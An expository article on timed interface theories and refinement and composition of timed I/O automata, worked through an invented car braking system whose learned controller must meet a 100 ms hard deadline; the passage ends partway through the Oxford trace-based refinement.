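# Timed interface theories and the certification of learned controllers with hard deadlines

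## Components, deadlines and learned controllers

Timed interface theories are mathematical methods for designing systems whose parts have to act on time. They describe each part, called a component, by the inputs it accepts from the other parts, the outputs it sends them and the times permitted for each. From these descriptions, engineers can determine whether two components fit together, whether one can replace another, and what a component not yet built would have to do. Computer scientists have developed these theories since the early 2000s, largely for embedded systems such as the computers inside cars.

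Some controllers learn their behaviour in training, so nobody wrote it down beforehand. It isn't obvious that timed interface theories can help certify that such a controller always meets its deadlines. Much depends on what their theorems assume about a component.

### A braking system with a missing part

Suppose a car's braking system must output "brake" within 100 milliseconds (ms) of receiving the input "obstacle". The system and all its figures are invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Three components share the work. The middle one doesn't exist yet, but its makers intend to train it.

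| Component | Input | Output | Time from input to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | obstacle | detection | 20 to 30 ms |
| Controller (missing) | detection | command | to be determined |
| Brake unit | command | brake | 5 to 15 ms |
| Whole system | obstacle | brake | at most 100 ms |

An output is an event whose timing the component controls, and an input is an event whose timing its environment controls. The environment is everything the component interacts with, including other components. So "detection" is an output of the detector and an input of the controller, and the controller's environment includes both the brake unit and the road. The detector cannot postpone the appearance of an obstacle. *Timed I/O Automata* (Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) defines components so that each has some response to every input at every moment, because nothing can stop the environment from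 sending one.

The table deliberately gives ranges. A detector that always answers after 22 ms fits the description "20 to 30 ms", and so does one that always answers after 29 ms. A timed description that allows such variation is a specification, and the concrete devices that fit it are its implementations.

A time limit can apply to a component or to its environment. Chilton, Kwiatkowska and Wang (2012), in *Revisiting Timed Specification Theories*, give the example of a printer controller. The controller sends the print order exactly one time unit after a job starts. The printer then has 10 time units to acknowledge the job, and after the acknowledgement the controller has 5 to report that the job is finished. The first and last limits are guarantees by the controller. The 10-unit limit is an assumption about the printer, so the controller has not broken a guarantee if the printer takes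 11. This distinction matters when different companies make the controller and the printer, because it shows whose part is at fault.

### Hard deadlines

The 100 ms limit is a hard deadline, which means that missing it even once counts as a system failure. *About Real-time*, an introduction by the real-time systems group at RPTU, a German university, calls a task hard if one missed deadline may have catastrophic consequences. Its examples include aircraft and nuclear power plant controllers. With a soft deadline, a few misses only make the system perform worse.

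An average response time can't show that a system always meets a hard deadline. A braking system that responds in 60 ms on 999,999 occasions and in 400 ms on the millionth has an average barely above 60 ms, but the one late response means it has failed. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 11 metres in 400 ms. RPTU compares this to crossing a river, where safety depends on the deepest point rather than the average depth.

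Testing has the same problem, since even a very long series of tests may miss the worst case. The RPTU group therefore wants a proof, before anyone deploys the system, that it will meet every deadline. But the standard methods that return a plain yes or no need precise assumptions about each task that hold for the system's entire lifetime. This requirement would be hard to meet for a controller that kept learning after delivery.

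### What a clock does

To prove anything about deadlines, engineers need a model in which time passes. The usual one comes from *A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994), which adds a finite number of clocks to an ordinary diagram of states and arrows. Each clock is a stopwatch that starts at zero and runs at the same rate as the others, and an arrow may reset it to zero. *Model Checking Real-Time Systems* (Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a computer mouse, where two presses of the button less than 300 ms apart make a double click. A single clock, reset at the first press and read at the second, is enough to tell whether the presses make a double click.

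The brake unit also needs only one clock, x. When "command" arrives, x resets to zero and the unit enters a waiting location. The arrow labelled "brake" has a condition, called a guard, that x ≥ 5, so the unit may not brake until 5 ms have passed. The waiting location has a condition, called an invariant, that x ≤ 15, so the unit may not wait longer than 15 ms.

The guard and the invariant are both necessary. The guard only allows the output, so with the guard alone, a unit that waited an hour before braking would still match the description. The invariant forces the output to occur. A second clock, reset when "obstacle" arrives, can measure the 100 ms for the whole system. A diagram like this, with its arrows sorted into inputs and outputs, is a timed I/O automaton.

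### Why engineers verify a system part by part

The braking system has only three components and a handful of clocks, so engineers could build a single model of the whole system and check it with a program. This works for small systems but scales badly.

Clocks take real values, so even the brake unit has infinitely many states, since having waited 7 ms and having waited 7.01 ms are different states. Checking methods handle this by sorting clock readings into finitely many regions, groups of readings from which the model can take the same steps in the same order. Bouyer and colleagues work through a toy system in which a process asks for a resource, uses it and gives it back. The system has two clocks, no time constant larger than 2, and 28 regions. By the same counting rule, adding a second identical process with its own clock raises the count to 248, and adding a third raises it to 2,800.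 The locations of the components multiply as well, three for each process and two for the resource, although the system can't reach every combination. Checking programs use coarser groupings than regions, which helps a lot in many cases, but growth is still exponential in the worst case.

*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) describes manufacturers who assemble subsystems from different suppliers, each with its own design methods, software architecture and hardware. Mistakes in how the subsystems fit together are found late, when they are most expensive to correct. The paper cites a 2008 industry survey by VDC Research in which 63% of automotive tasks in system integration, test and verification ran late, against about 30% in architecture design and specification. Benveniste and colleagues acknowledge that the survey is old. Its figures also don't show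 how many delays better interface descriptions would have prevented, but they are consistent with the complaint that suppliers leave too many assumptions about each other's parts unstated.

Verification by parts addresses both problems. The engineers write a specification for each component and prove once that any components meeting these specifications will together meet the system's requirement. Each supplier then only has to show that its component meets its specification. If a new version of the brake unit meets the old specification, the proof about the whole car still holds. The relation that allows this replacement is called refinement. Verification by parts would be especially convenient for a learned controller, because each round of retraining in effect produces a new component.

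### Controllers that come out of training

A controller's specification contains requirements such as "after a detection, send the command within so many milliseconds", and a programmer writes code to meet them. The code may contain errors, but a reviewer can compare it with the specification and ask which lines are meant to meet each requirement.

A learned controller, or learned policy, acquires its mapping from observations to commands through training. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In imitation learning, a training program adjusts the parameters until the network's commands resemble those of a good driver. In reinforcement learning, the program tests the network's commands and adjusts the parameters to favour those that earn a higher reward. Engineers can include a penalty for lateness in the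 reward, which makes lateness less common in training but does not rule it out. The trained parameters also contain no line that a reviewer could compare with the timing requirement.

NVIDIA's driving model is a real example of a learned controller, though much larger than the braking system needs. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a network that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short piece of reasoning in words, and then produces a path for roughly the next six seconds. Its training combined imitation with reinforcement learning. The paper presents it as part of a move from separate modules for perception, prediction and planning towards networks trained as one piece, and counts it as an advantage that this "eliminates manually engineered interfaces". Losing those interfaces makes it harder to verify the system by parts, because interfaces are where the specifications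 go. Only the outer boundary remains, with sensor data going in and a path coming out. The invented braking system is easier to verify by parts because its detector and brake unit stay separate and only the controller is learned.

Published response times for this model vary widely. *Alpamayo-R1* gives 99 ms in road tests, while *FlashDrive* (2026) gives 703.8 ms for the Alpamayo 1 model before its speed improvements and 155.4 ms after them. Different hardware and software may well explain most of the gap, but some of the variation comes from the model itself. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the released code and found that the reasoning step takes longer the more text the model generates. The model picks each piece of text partly at random, so two runs on the same images can produce different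 amounts of text and take different times. Their measurements are averages over 100 runs, which help identify what to speed up but do not show the worst case.

Machine learning researchers and safety engineers also work differently. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), research in image recognition has concentrated on the performance of individual components, and much less on the systems that contain them. The National Academies conclude that aligning machine learning with safety engineering standards will require changes in research, training and engineering practice. Interface theories start from the combined system, so they at least address the level that this research has neglected.

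### Two decades of interface theories

*Interface automata* (de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2001) describes the order in which a software component expects others to call it and the order in which it calls them, but not the timing. Under its optimistic definition, two components are compatible if at least one environment exists in which they work together. *Timed interfaces* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Stoelinga, 2002) added the times of inputs and outputs and treated a component as a game between two players, one choosing the inputs and the other the outputs. It gave a way to check whether two timed interfaces were compatible, but not whether one component could replace another. David, Larsen and colleagues, a group centred on Aalborg University in Denmark, filled that gap in *Timed I/O Automata* (2010). They presented what they called the first game-based specification theory for timed systems,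 with refinement, composition, and a quotient operation that computes the requirement on a missing component. In 2023, Goorden and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2010 paper, corrected a number of its definitions, including the quotient's, and gave proofs for all the theorems. The 2023 version is therefore the better source for deriving a requirement for a missing controller.

Meanwhile, Chilton and colleagues at Oxford objected that the Aalborg refinement is too strict and rejects some harmless replacements. Under their refinement, one component may replace another if every environment that worked without errors before still does so afterwards. They also dropped the rule that a component must accept every input at all times, so an input at the wrong moment counts as an error. Their first version allowed a component to stop time, which made the mathematics much simpler, but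 few real devices can do this. *Revisiting Timed Specification Theory II* (Chilton, Kwiatkowska and Wang, 2013) removed this ability.

### The question

In the Aalborg theory, an implementation has what Goorden and colleagues call "fixed timing behavior", meaning that its outputs occur at predictable times. This is a fair idealisation of the brake unit, because its maker knows how it works and can state its slowest response time. Given that figure, the theorems yield a timing guarantee for the whole car.

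None of this rules out neural networks outright. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) combines a proof about a network with a proof about the system around it to show that a mathematical model of a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely. This approach requires a proof about the network first. For the braking system, that proof would have to cover the time between "detection" and "command" on every occasion, for a component whose behaviour was learned in training instead of written by its makers. The theory assumes that a component's behaviour is fixed and known, so what can engineers use it to prove about a learned component?

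## Timed specifications and what counts as an implementation

The Aalborg theory defines "fixed and known" as a set of conditions on a timed I/O transition system, which lists everything a component could do from one moment to the next. The list is infinite, so engineers work with a timed I/O automaton, a finite diagram that generates it.

### States, actions and delays

A timed I/O transition system has a set of states, including an initial state, and a finite set of actions, each either an input or an output. An action moves the component instantly from one state to another. A delay of d time units also moves it from one state to another, but without an action. By convention, inputs end in a question mark and outputs in an exclamation mark, so "command" appears as command! in the controller and as command? in the brake unit.

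For the brake unit, a state is a location together with a clock reading, such as "waiting, x = 7". A delay of 8 ms leads from there to "waiting, x = 15". The invariant x ≤ 15 rules out a delay of 9 ms. The output brake! is possible immediately, since x is already at least 5.

Delays must obey three rules:

- Time determinism: a given delay from a given state leads to only one state.
- Time reflexivity: a delay of 0 leaves the state unchanged.
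- Time additivity: the component can wait d₁ + d₂ exactly when it can wait d₁ and then d₂, and both ways end in the same state.

Proofs rely on these properties constantly, though they look too obvious to state. Additivity, for example, makes it possible to split a long wait in two at whatever moment an input arrives.

In the automaton, each arrow, or edge, has an action, a guard and a list of clocks to reset. This is how the detector and the brake unit look when written out in full, with all times in milliseconds:

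| Component | Location | Invariant | Action | Guard | Reset | Next location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | idle | none | obstacle? | none | y | detecting |
| Detector | detecting | y ≤ 30 | detection! | y ≥ 20 | none | idle |
| Detector | detecting | y ≤ 30 | obstacle? | none | none | detecting |
| Brake unit | idle | none | command? | none | x | waiting |
| Brake unit | waiting | x ≤ 15 | brake! | x ≥ 5 | none | idle |
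| Brake unit | waiting | x ≤ 15 | command? | none | none | waiting |

The third row covers a second obstacle that appears while the detector is still processing the first. The detector stays in the same location and does not reset its clock, y. If this edge reset y, an obstacle every 10 ms would keep y below 20 forever, and the detector would never report anything. Both versions are valid automata, and nothing in the theory determines which one matches the device.

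This limit applies to any model. In *New Results on Timed Specifications*, Bourke, David and colleagues modelled a small infrared distance sensor and its driver software from a timing diagram. Because guards compare clocks with whole numbers, the model counts time in units of 0.1 ms, so 0.2 ms is written as 2. They concede that only informal argument can justify the match between their automaton and the diagram. Some real drivers react as soon as the sensor signals that it has finished, without waiting out the full measuring time that the diagram prescribes.

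### What every specification must satisfy

Bourke and colleagues had to draw two models of the driver, one for each habit, because a single model of both would not have been deterministic. In a deterministic specification, the same action from the same state always leads to the same next state. Such a specification can still allow a choice of timing. The brake unit may brake at any time from 5 ms to 15 ms, but it is deterministic because each delay leads to only one state, and brake! leads from there to only one state.

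*Real-Time Specifications*, an earlier account of the same theory by David, Larsen and colleagues, gives two reasons for requiring specifications to be deterministic. The engineers they had worked with preferred to write deterministic specifications. Determinism also helps ensure that one specification refines another exactly when every implementation of the first is also an implementation of the second.

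Neumann and Giese (2013), in *Scalable Compatibility for Embedded Real-Time Components via Language Progressive Timed Automata*, consider a ban on nondeterminism much too restrictive. Suppliers often leave some settings open until someone assembles the system, such as the order in which a component's parts run, and a nondeterministic model is a natural way to represent this. If a setting only affects when an output comes, a deterministic specification can cover it with a range of times, but their objection still applies if the setting changes how the component reacts afterwards and no visible action marks the difference.

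Input-enabledness requires every state to respond to every input, which is why the detector has a third row. A designer must describe what happens when an input arrives, even if it is unwelcome. David and colleagues illustrate this with a model of an academic researcher who turns coffee and tea into publications. If tea arrives after more than 15 time units of waiting, the researcher moves to a location named "Stuck", where later behaviour is undefined.

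Input-enabledness sets no limit on how many inputs may arrive, which is a problem in practice. Neumann and Giese point out that an input-enabled component must be able to receive a million signals in any period, however short, which would take nearly unlimited resources. In the table, ignoring a surplus obstacle takes the detector no time, but on a real processor it takes some, and a large enough burst could push the detection past 30 ms. So a maker who declares a component input-enabled should be able to name the highest input rate at which the stated times still hold.

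### What makes a specification an implementation

In the Aalborg theory, an implementation is itself a specification, one that satisfies two further conditions.

Output urgency requires that no time can pass in a state where an output is possible. The brake unit in the table fails this test because at x = 5 it may either brake or keep waiting. Changing the guard to x ≥ 8 and the invariant to x ≤ 8 makes it an implementation that brakes exactly 8 ms after a command. Goorden and colleagues call this "fixed timing behavior". The condition is meant to distinguish a description that leaves choices open from a device in which those choices have been made. No physical device brakes after exactly 8 ms, so the condition is an idealisation even for simple hardware.

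The condition allows output times to vary, as long as the state determines them. For example, a brake unit that takes 8 ms to respond to its first command and 12 ms to respond to every later one qualifies if its state records whether the first command has already come. A controller can also take longer on some inputs than on others if its state includes whatever the time depends on, though it may not be possible to write down such a state for a learned policy. The condition fixes only when an output comes, so if two different outputs are possible at that moment, the implementation may produce either.

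The other condition is independent progress. In every state, the component must be able either to delay for any length of time or to produce an output after some delay, possibly 0. David and colleagues require this so that time can advance without help from the environment.

The condition rules out controllers that can stop time while they wait for an input. Suppose the brake unit also acknowledged each command, and the controller's designer expected the acknowledgement within 15 ms. The designer might mistakenly express this by giving the controller a location with the invariant z ≤ 15 and the input "acknowledged" as the only way out. When z reaches 15, time can't advance and the controller has no output to give, so the acknowledgement is the only thing that can happen, and in the model it always arrives in time. The real brake unit could still acknowledge late, so a deadline proof that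 relied on the controller stopping time would be worthless.

### Specifications that nothing can implement

A specification is consistent if at least one implementation satisfies it. Goorden and colleagues give the example of a location with the invariant x ≤ 4 whose output has the guard x ≥ 5. The invariant keeps x from passing 4, so the output can never occur. They call such a state an immediate error because time must stop at some point and no output is possible before then, which is exactly when independent progress fails.

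A specification may contain immediate errors and still be consistent, because an implementation may be able to avoid them. It can do so if the component has a winning strategy in a game where the component chooses delays and outputs and the environment chooses inputs. A winning strategy is one that never enters an error, whatever inputs the environment chooses.

The algorithm that solves this game works backwards. It starts with the set of immediate errors and, in each round, adds every state in which the component has no safe plan. A plan is either to wait forever or to wait for some time and then produce a particular output. It is safe if neither the waiting, nor the output, nor any input that might arrive in the meantime leads into the set. The algorithm stops when a round adds nothing new (a fixpoint), which must eventually happen because clock readings fall into finitely many regions.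 The specification is consistent exactly when the initial state is not in the final set.

Suppose a typo gave the brake unit the invariant x ≤ 4 instead of x ≤ 15. Every waiting state would then be an immediate error, and a further command would only lead back to waiting. The next round would add the idle location to the error states, because a command may arrive there at any moment and the unit has no output that lets it leave. The unit starts in idle, so no implementation would exist.

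The result is different if the unit can avoid the error. Suppose it begins with a self-test, timed by a clock w, and must output "ready" within 20 ms, after which it behaves correctly. A command during the first 10 ms of the test also leads to correct behaviour, but from w = 10 on, a command leads to the waiting location with the typing error. Every self-test state with w ≥ 10 is then an error, because the environment could send a command immediately. While w is below 10, the unit can avoid these states by outputting "ready" before w reaches 10, so the specification is consistent.

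Adversarial pruning removes the error states and every transition that leads to them. In this example, the self-test must then finish in under 10 ms, a stricter limit than the designer wrote. Goorden and colleagues prove that pruning loses no implementations, since a device that took 15 ms over its self-test could never have satisfied the specification. The pruning is adversarial because it assumes the worst possible environment. If the makers of the other components promised that no command would arrive between 10 and 20 ms, the unit could take its full 20 ms. Pruning matters most when engineers combine specifications, because two sensible specifications can together create errors that neither contains alone.

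### Writing down what a component expects

A promise of that kind is an assumption about the environment, and Chilton and colleagues at Oxford built their theory so that an interface can contain it. Without input-enabledness, a state may lack a transition for an input, which means that the component assumes the input won't come at that moment. Beside its invariant, each location also has a co-invariant, which limits how long the environment may wait before sending an input. Every timing condition then has one of four meanings:

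| | Only at permitted times | No later than a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Component's outputs (guarantee) | guard on an output edge | invariant |
| Environment's inputs (assumption) | guard on an input edge | co-invariant |

A job scheduler sends the printer controller the input "start". The scheduler must send "start" before its clock x passes 100. It then resets x and waits for "finish", with the guard 5 ≤ x ≤ 8 on that input. There is no co-invariant, so the scheduler will wait forever if necessary. It assumes only that if "finish" comes, it comes between 5 and 8 time units after "start".

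The printer controller can miss that window, because its exact wait of 1 unit and its limits of 10 and 5 units allow "finish" to come anywhere from 1 to 16 units after "start". Changing when the printer sends its acknowledgement wouldn't solve the problem, since the controller can then take anywhere from 0 to 5 units to issue "finish" and the scheduler's window is only 3 units wide. The makers of the two components can discover this from the interfaces before they build anything.

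The theory adds two special states to record which side is at fault. The error state, written ⊥, represents a broken assumption, such as an input at a forbidden time or a delay beyond a co-invariant. The timestop state, written ⊤, represents a broken guarantee. A component enters it by producing an output that its specification rules out or by letting time run past an invariant. Chilton and colleagues admit that holding the component responsible for a forbidden delay looks surprising, since neither side controls time. But this choice means the component must produce an output when it reaches the invariant's limit, because waiting longer would violate its guarantee.

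In the 2012 version, a component could also enter timestop to its own advantage, because no error could occur afterwards. Components in the 2013 version could not do this, but time could still get stuck in states where a component can neither wait long enough nor produce an output. The definition of such a state matches the Aalborg definition of an immediate error, and the Oxford theory also removes these states by solving a game. The two groups treat inputs differently but agree that no component may depend on an input to let time continue.

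The Oxford notation has a practical advantage for the braking system. The controller's maker could put a guard on "detection" to state that detections arrive at least 50 ms apart, and the controller would then not have to handle a million of them at once. In the Aalborg notation, the maker would draw an extra edge for early detections, leading to a location like "Stuck". But somebody must check assumptions against the rest of the system. Neumann and Giese complain that in frameworks that rely on a helpful environment, this check covers all the interfaces together, so it scales badly and can reveal details that suppliers would prefer to keep private.

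### Components that stop time by acting

Goorden and colleagues acknowledge that a component can satisfy independent progress and still stop time by acting infinitely often within a finite period (Zeno behaviour). David and colleagues describe a vending machine that gives away free tea every 5 time units. Its location has the invariant y ≤ 5, the output tea! has the guard y = 5, and each tea resets y. They note that without the reset, time would stop. The machine would then serve infinitely many teas at the same instant, but it would still pass the formal test for independent progress because it can always produce another tea at y = 5.

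In that case the fault is visible in the machine itself, but often it isn't. Suppose a brake unit acknowledges every command immediately, and a controller answers every acknowledgement with an immediate new command. Each is harmless on its own, but together they exchange signals forever without their clocks advancing. The theory therefore doesn't exclude such behaviour component by component, because whether time advances can also depend on the environment. This is a serious danger for deadline proofs. A system whose clocks never reach 100 ms never misses a 100 ms deadline, so the proof would succeed even though the modelled system could not exist.

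Bourke and colleagues check whether a component can keep time passing. They add a small looping automaton, called a monitor, that takes one time unit per round, and ask whether the component has a strategy that makes the monitor complete infinitely many rounds. Input-enabledness complicates this check because the environment can always send one more input, so it could keep time from advancing and make the component lose the game through no fault of its own. One remedy, which goes back to de Alfaro and colleagues, is to record which side made each move and let the environment lose if, from some point on, it is always to blame. Another is to limit how many inputs may directly follow one another, which the group's software tool, Ecdar, can do with a counter.

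Chilton and colleagues assume in their 2013 theory that Zeno behaviour doesn't occur. For fully automatic checking they need the stronger condition that there is a fixed limit k on the number of actions within one time unit. Any real processor has such a limit, so the condition is mild for a physical component, though its maker still has to find a value of k that holds under every load.

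## Refinement and composition: replacing a part without re-proving the whole

In the Aalborg theory, one component can replace another if its specification refines the other's. A specification S refines a specification T, written S ≤ T, if S accepts every input that T accepts and allows no output or delay that T forbids.

Goorden and colleagues define this state by state. Suppose for now that S and T have the same inputs and outputs. Then S refines T if there is a set R of pairs of states, one from S and one from T, that contains the pair of initial states and meets three conditions for every pair (s, t) in it:

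- Inputs: if T can receive an input in t and move to t′, then S can receive the same input in s and move to some s′, and (s′, t′) is also in R.
- Outputs: if S can produce an output in s and move to s′, then T can produce the same output in t and move to some t′, and (s′, t′) is also in R.
- Delays: if S can wait d time units in s and end in s′, then T can wait equally long in t and end in some t′, and (s′, t′) is also in R.

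When a component S replaces a component T, S has to match T's inputs, and T has to match S's outputs and delays. Computer scientists call this relation an alternating timed simulation because the side that has to do the matching changes, depending on whether the environment or the component makes the choice. The environment chooses the inputs and the component chooses everything else, so the replacement may not refuse an input that T accepted, but it may use fewer of T's outputs and delays.

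David, Larsen and colleagues, in *Methodologies for Specification of Real-Time Systems Using Timed I/O Automata*, describe the refinement check as a game. An attacker chooses outputs and delays in S and inputs in T, and a defender must match each move in the other specification. Refinement fails exactly when the attacker can reach a point where the defender cannot match the move. The group's tool, Ecdar, solves this game and returns the winner's strategy. After a failed check, an engineer can play the defender in the simulator to see where the specification goes wrong.

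Specification S may have outputs that T lacks, and T may have inputs that S lacks. When either specification takes one of these extra actions, the other stays in its current state. The braking system needs this freedom because its three components together output "detection", "command" and "brake", while the requirement on the whole system mentions only "obstacle" and "brake". The 2010 version of the theory required both specifications to have the same actions, so a designer had to add loops to the requirement for every internal signal. The newer definition's one drawback is that S₁ ≤ S₂ and S₂ ≤ S₃ together imply S₁ ≤ S₃ only if no output of S₁ is an input of S₃.

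### Two controllers and a limit of 55 ms

The detector takes up to 30 ms and the brake unit up to 15 ms, which leaves the controller at most 55 of the 100 ms. The specification of this limit has two locations, idle and deciding. In idle, the input "detection" resets a clock z and leads to deciding, which has the invariant z ≤ 55. The output "command" has no guard and leads back to idle. Further detections in deciding change neither the location nor z.

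A controller that answers in 10 to 50 ms has the same two locations, but its invariant is z ≤ 50 and its output has the guard z ≥ 10. To show that it refines the limit, let R contain every pair in which both specifications are in the same location and their clocks show the same reading. All three conditions hold:

| Condition | Controller (10 to 50 ms) | Limit (at most 55 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | a detection starts the clock in idle and changes nothing in deciding | the same |
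| Outputs | "command" possible from 10 to 50 ms | "command" possible from 0 to 55 ms |
| Delays | can wait in deciding until 50 ms | can wait in deciding until 55 ms |

A controller that answers in 10 to 60 ms fails the condition on delays. The attacker sends a detection and lets 56 ms pass in the controller, but the limit has to leave its waiting location by 55 ms, so the defender loses. The defender loses even if the controller nearly always answers within 20 ms, because the attacker may choose any delay that its specification permits.

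None of the three conditions forces the controller to send a command. Suppose a faulty specification had the invariant z ≤ 20 in deciding and no output there. It would refine the limit because it would never send a late command or wait longer than 20 ms, but it would avoid waiting longer only by stopping time at 20 ms. Independent progress rules this out by requiring that a component can always either wait forever or eventually produce an output. The guarantee that a command comes within 55 ms therefore depends on both refinement, which prevents the controller from waiting any longer, and independent progress, which prevents it from stopping time instead.

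### Faster is not always better

Any quicker controller also meets the 55 ms limit, because that limit sets no minimum time. Other specifications do, such as the job scheduler of Chilton and colleagues, which accepts "finish" only from 5 to 8 time units after "start". If that window is the specification, a printer controller that always finishes after 6 units refines it, but one that always finishes after 4 does not. The attacker can play "finish" at 4, when the specification does not allow that output.

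Suppose engineers specified that the first version of a learned controller answers in 10 to 50 ms, and the retrained version answers in 6 to 30 ms. The retrained version doesn't refine the first, because the first specification doesn't allow a command as early as 6 ms. But it does refine the 55 ms limit, and the rest of the car doesn't need the 10 ms lower bound. Engineers should therefore compare each new version with the loosest specification the other components can tolerate, which the quotient computes, rather than with the previous version.

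### Refinement and sets of implementations

Goorden and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that refinement between specifications also applies to the devices that suppliers build to implement them. If S and T have the same actions and are locally consistent, S ≤ T holds exactly when every implementation of S is also an implementation of T. A specification is locally consistent if every state allows independent progress. Adversarial pruning turns any consistent specification into a locally consistent one with the same implementations, so this restriction is minor.

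One direction follows from transitivity, since an implementation P satisfies S if P ≤ S, and P ≤ S and S ≤ T together give P ≤ T. The other direction depends on determinism. Let R contain every pair (s, t) for which all implementations of S starting from s are also implementations of T starting from t. The proof must show that R meets the three conditions.

Suppose an input i leads S from s to s′, and let Q be any implementation of S from s′. We can add a new initial state to Q, from which i leads to Q's old initial state and every other input leads to some suitable implementation. The result implements S from s, so it also implements T from t. Because T is deterministic, i leads from t to a single state t′, so Q implements T from t′. If i could lead from t to several states, one implementation might fit only the first and another only the second, and no single state of T could be paired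 with s′ for both.

Local consistency is also necessary for inclusion of implementations to imply refinement. A specification whose deciding location has the invariant z ≤ 60 and no output has no implementations, so its set of implementations is a subset of every other specification's. But it can wait for 60 ms, so it does not refine the 55 ms limit.

The theorem means that if a check fails, at least one device allowed by the specification breaks the limit. The 10-to-60 ms controller, for example, fails because it allows implementations such as a device that always answers after 58 ms. A single successful check covers infinitely many possible devices.

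### Combining components

Refinement compares two descriptions of the same part. For statements about the whole car, engineers combine the descriptions of its parts by parallel composition, written S ∥ T. Two specifications can be combined if they have no output in common, since otherwise two components would control the same event. A state of the combination is a pair, one state from each component, and it changes by three rules:

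- If both components have an action, they take it together.
- If only one has it, that component moves and the other stays in its state.
- Time can pass only if both can wait equally long.

When one component's output is another's input, the shared action is an output of the composition, and the environment can no longer send it. In the automaton for S ∥ T, each location pairs a location of S with one of T and keeps both invariants. An edge for a shared action requires both guards to hold and applies both sets of resets.

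Chilton and colleagues use similar rules in the Oxford theory, but there an input that arrives outside its guard leads to the error state ⊥. They combine the scheduler, with locations A and B, and the printer controller, with locations 1 to 4. The clock x measures the time since "start":

| Location | Next event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | the scheduler sends "start" within 100 time units | B2, with x reset to 0 |
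| B2 | the controller sends "print" after exactly 1 unit | B3 |
| B3 | the printer acknowledges the job within 10 units | B4 |
| B3 | the printer does not acknowledge in time | ⊥ |
| B4 | the controller sends "finish" within 5 units, with 5 ≤ x ≤ 8 | A1 |
| B4 | the controller sends "finish" within 5 units, with x outside this window | ⊥ |

The error in B4 occurs if the printer acknowledges half a unit after "print" and the controller sends "finish" half a unit later. Then x is 2, and the combination goes to ⊥. A slow printer can cause the same error. If it acknowledges 9 units after "print" and the controller takes 2 more, "finish" arrives at x = 12. The controller keeps its guarantees in both cases, so the error comes from a mismatch between the two specifications.

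The scheduler's window is narrower than the controller's 5 units, so no printer can prevent the error, and the two are incompatible even under the optimistic definition. A modified controller could avoid this by also measuring the time since "start". If the acknowledgement arrived before x = 8, the controller would send "finish" only when x is between 5 and 8, while still meeting its own 5-unit limit. This controller refines the old one because it only removes some of the times at which "finish" was allowed. It works with every printer that acknowledges within 7 units of "print", so a compatible environment now exists. The makers would still have to get the printer's manufacturer to promise 7 units instead of 10.

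### A requirement that is too narrow

The combined braking system brakes 35 to 95 ms after a single obstacle with the 10-to-50 ms controller, but could take 105 ms with the 10-to-60 ms controller.

Surprisingly, even the first combination may fail to refine the requirement. Suppose the requirement has two locations. An obstacle leads from idle to waiting and resets a clock u, waiting has the invariant u ≤ 100, and "brake" leads back to idle. Obstacles appear at 0 and 21 ms:

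| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | first obstacle |
| 20 ms | first detection |
| 21 ms | second obstacle |
| 30 ms | first command |
| 35 ms | first brake; the requirement returns to idle |
| 41 ms | second detection |
| 51 ms | second command |
| 56 ms | second brake, which the requirement does not allow in idle |

Every component has met its deadline, and the car has braked within 100 ms of both obstacles. The requirement is at fault because it forbids a harmless second braking. Adding a loop that allows "brake" in the idle state fixes this. The car still brakes within 95 ms of every obstacle, because the detector reports the obstacle within 30 ms, the controller sends a command within 50 ms of that report, and the brake unit acts within 15 ms of the command.

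The Aalborg group had a similar surprise with its running example, a university that should turn grants into patents. David and colleagues combined a vending machine, a researcher and an administration, and found that the combined system did not refine the requirement. The machine may give out free tea, the researcher can publish after drinking it, and the administration turns the publication into a patent that no grant has paid for. UPPAAL's *ECDAR Case Studies and Examples* places the error in the requirement, not the components, and corrects it with a loop that allows patents in the initial location.

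### Exchanging a certified part

Theorem 8 of Goorden and colleagues shows that composition preserves refinement. If S₁ ≤ S₂, then S₁ ∥ T ≤ S₂ ∥ T for every T that can be combined with S₁. T receives nothing from S₁ that S₂ could not have sent at the same time. Because composition preserves it, refinement is called a precongruence.

Let D be the detector, C the specification of the controller, B the brake unit and W the corrected requirement on the whole system. Suppose an authority has accepted a proof that D ∥ C ∥ B ≤ W, and the supplier later delivers a new controller C′. If C′ ≤ C, Theorem 8 gives

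D ∥ C′ ∥ B ≤ D ∥ C ∥ B ≤ W,

so the new car meets the requirement as well. The supplier has to compare two descriptions of a controller, each with one clock, and nobody has to look at the detector or the brake unit again. The supplier doesn't even need to know how they work.

*Methodologies for Specification of Real-Time Systems* gives an example of a replacement that fails. In the version of the university that meets its requirement, the administration ignores publications it has not paid for. David and colleagues replaced it with one that differs in a single transition. If a publication arrives while the new administration is in its initial location, the administration accepts it and prepares a patent. The whole university then no longer refines its requirement, even though the change looks like an improvement. Checking the new administration against the old one would have revealed the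 problem without involving the other two components.

The local check is sufficient but not necessary. A controller that responds in 10 to 52 ms doesn't refine one that responds in 10 to 50 ms, although the car would still brake within 97 ms. When a local check fails, engineers can try to prove the whole system again or find a looser specification for the part.

Theorem 8 also covers only the interactions between components that occur through actions and time. If the new controller shares a processor with the brake unit's software and slows it down, B no longer describes the brake unit, so the argument fails. For a learned controller, somebody must also establish that C′ describes the retrained network.

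### The Oxford objection

Chilton and colleagues define a new component as refining an old one if it causes no new error in any environment. An environment Q is any component whose inputs are the old component's outputs and whose outputs are the old component's inputs. If the old component combined with Q never reaches ⊥, the new component combined with Q must never reach it either. No more permissive relation could guarantee this, because the definition requires nothing else.

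Nobody can test infinitely many environments, so Chilton and colleagues prove that refinement is equivalent to a condition on traces. A timed trace is a finite record of actions and delays, such as "detection, 42 ms, command". They give every component three sets of traces. The first contains the traces that lead to an error. The second adds the ordinary traces, and the third adds those that end in timestop, the state in which time has stopped and no error can occur. A new component refines an old one exactly when each of its three sets is contained in the corresponding set of the old one.

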